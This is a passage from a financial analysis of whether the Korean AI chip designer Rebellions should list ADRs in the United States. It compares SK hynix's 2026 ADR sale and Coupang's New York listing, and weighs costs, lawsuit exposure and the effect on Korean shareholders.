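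SK hynix could reduce the premium by raising the limit, but it said on 29 July that it had made no decision and would have to consider the regulations (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "30일부터 ADR 원주 전환 가능…전환 한도 1779만주*). Two other remedies are under discussion, issuing more ADRs and buying back Seoul shares (노, 2026, *美 50% 비싼 SK하이닉스···ADR 프리미엄 언제까지*). Edaily's *SK하이닉스 ADR 美서 49% 비싼데…본주 바꿔 팔 수 없는 이유* (2026) found that the limit was still full by November. The premium could last for years. ADRs of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, which have a similar restriction, cost an average of 12.6 percent more than its Taiwan shares over the past five years.

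Rebellions could avoid much of this by setting its limit well above the number of shares it first issues as ADRs. It might not want to, because a company whose ADRs trade at a premium can raise more money from each new share it sells in the United States.

### Why SK hynix is a weak guide

SK hynix was worth more than $1 trillion when it sold its ADRs, according to Axios' *SK Hynix plans $28 billion stock offering* (2026). That was over 400 times Rebellions' March valuation, and the ADR sale raised more than 11 times that valuation. SK hynix sold new shares equal to only 2.5 percent of its existing ones. If Rebellions sold the same proportion at its March valuation, it would raise 85 billion won, or about $57 million, and its ADRs would probably trade so little that large funds would ignore them.

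The two companies are also very different investments. SK hynix made a net profit of 40.3 trillion won in the first quarter of 2026 and had 56 percent of the HBM market. Americans could compare it directly with Micron, a memory maker they already knew, and SK hynix was slightly cheaper, trading at 6.2 times expected earnings while Micron traded at 7. Rebellions has no earnings to compare, and its nearest American equivalent is Cerebras, whose shares were trading at less than half their offer price by late November.

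SK hynix also benefited from good timing. Its Seoul shares had risen more than 600 percent in a year, and Thomas Hayes, chairman of the investment firm Great Hill Capital, told Xinhua that the company and its bankers were taking advantage of "excessive valuations". An analyst at the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital thought the strong reception was a good sign for other AI listings (Morningstar's *SK Hynix stock surges in US IPO*). But by October several AI-related companies had postponed or dropped their listings, so SK hynix's success did little for smaller companies.

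If Rebellions listed in Korea on 30 June 2027, filed a draft with the SEC the same day and moved as fast as SK hynix did, its ADRs would start trading in mid-October. The process would probably take longer because American investors would want to see a few quarters of public results first, so 2028 seems more realistic.

### Korea first or the United States directly

Coupang, Korea's largest online retailer, listed on the New York Stock Exchange in March 2021 without listing in Korea. It sold shares at $35 each and raised about $4.6 billion. Its parent is an American company, so it sold ordinary shares instead of ADRs and has to report like other American companies. Its founder holds shares with 29 votes each, which let him keep control after the sale. Such shares would appeal to Park and Oh, whose stakes are small, but Rebellions' other shareholders would have to agree to give up influence.

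Rebellions is a Korean company, so to copy Coupang fully it would need to create an American parent and persuade dozens of shareholders to swap their shares for the parent's. They might have to pay tax on the exchange, and the government might object to moving a strategic chip designer under foreign ownership. Rebellions could instead list ADRs in New York without listing in Korea, as the Korean games company Gravity did on Nasdaq in 2005.

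American investors have far more money to put into technology shares than Korean investors do, and more analysts in the United States follow chip companies. But foreigners can already buy most shares listed in Korea, and large American institutions can often take part in a Korean IPO without the company registering with the SEC. A US listing mainly adds small investors and funds that can't or won't trade in Seoul. Rebellions would also stand out less in New York, where it would be one small chip company among many, than in Korea, where it is famous.

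Banks usually charge around 7 percent on small American IPOs, so raising $230 million might cost Rebellions $16 million in bank fees, about three-quarters of its 2025 revenue. SK hynix paid its underwriters about 1 percent of the money it raised. Lawyers and auditors would cost Rebellions several million dollars more, and part of that expense would recur every year. Listing in both countries would also mean paying two sets of advisers and following two sets of rules.

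Selling shares in the United States would expose Rebellions to shareholder lawsuits there. SK hynix warns in its prospectus that shareholders often sue companies with volatile share prices. In an American class action, a few investors can sue on behalf of everyone who bought shares during a certain period, so a lawsuit over even a modest fall in the price is expensive to defend. Shareholders sued Coupang in a US court in December 2025 over how it disclosed a huge leak of customer data, though most of the customers were in Korea.

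Rebellions' Korean registration statement will probably include a profit forecast for several years ahead. American companies rarely put such forecasts in an IPO prospectus, because the law that protects honest predictions from lawsuits doesn't cover IPOs. If Rebellions sold shares in the United States and then missed its forecast, the Korean document would be useful evidence for anyone suing it.

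Rebellions hasn't published the terms of the state-backed National Growth Fund's investment, so outsiders can't tell whether they restrict where the company lists. Park has linked the state's money to a commitment to the Korean market, and a listing only in New York wouldn't help officials who want stronger Korean exchanges. The state would have much less reason to object to ADRs issued after a Korean listing, because the company would stay Korean and its main listing would still be in Korea.

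Listing in Korea first therefore suits Rebellions better for now. The company already has banks and publicity there, and it can put off the costs of an American listing until it has enough sales to justify them. The main drawback is that it must satisfy the Korea Exchange and accept whatever price the Korean market offers in 2027.

### The effect on people who buy in Korea

A later sale of ADRs would change the value of the Korean shares less than the publicity might suggest. Suppose Rebellions has 110 million shares at 34,000 won after its IPO and sells another 11 million through ADRs. If it sells them 10 percent below the Seoul price, each share is worth about 33,690 won, a loss of 0.9 percent. If it sells them at a premium of 12.6 percent, the average for TSMC's ADRs, each share is worth about 34,390 won, a gain of 1.1 percent. Whether Rebellions would earn a good return on the money matters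 more to shareholders.

Korean shareholders also can't count on selling at the American price. SK hynix's premium appeared after the company had sold its ADRs, so most of the gain went to the people who bought them. Even if there had been room under the conversion limit, individuals in Korea couldn't convert their shares through their brokers' apps, and the paperwork meant that only institutions could do it in practice. Someone who pays more for Rebellions' shares in Seoul because they might one day be expensive in New York could lose money even if that happens.
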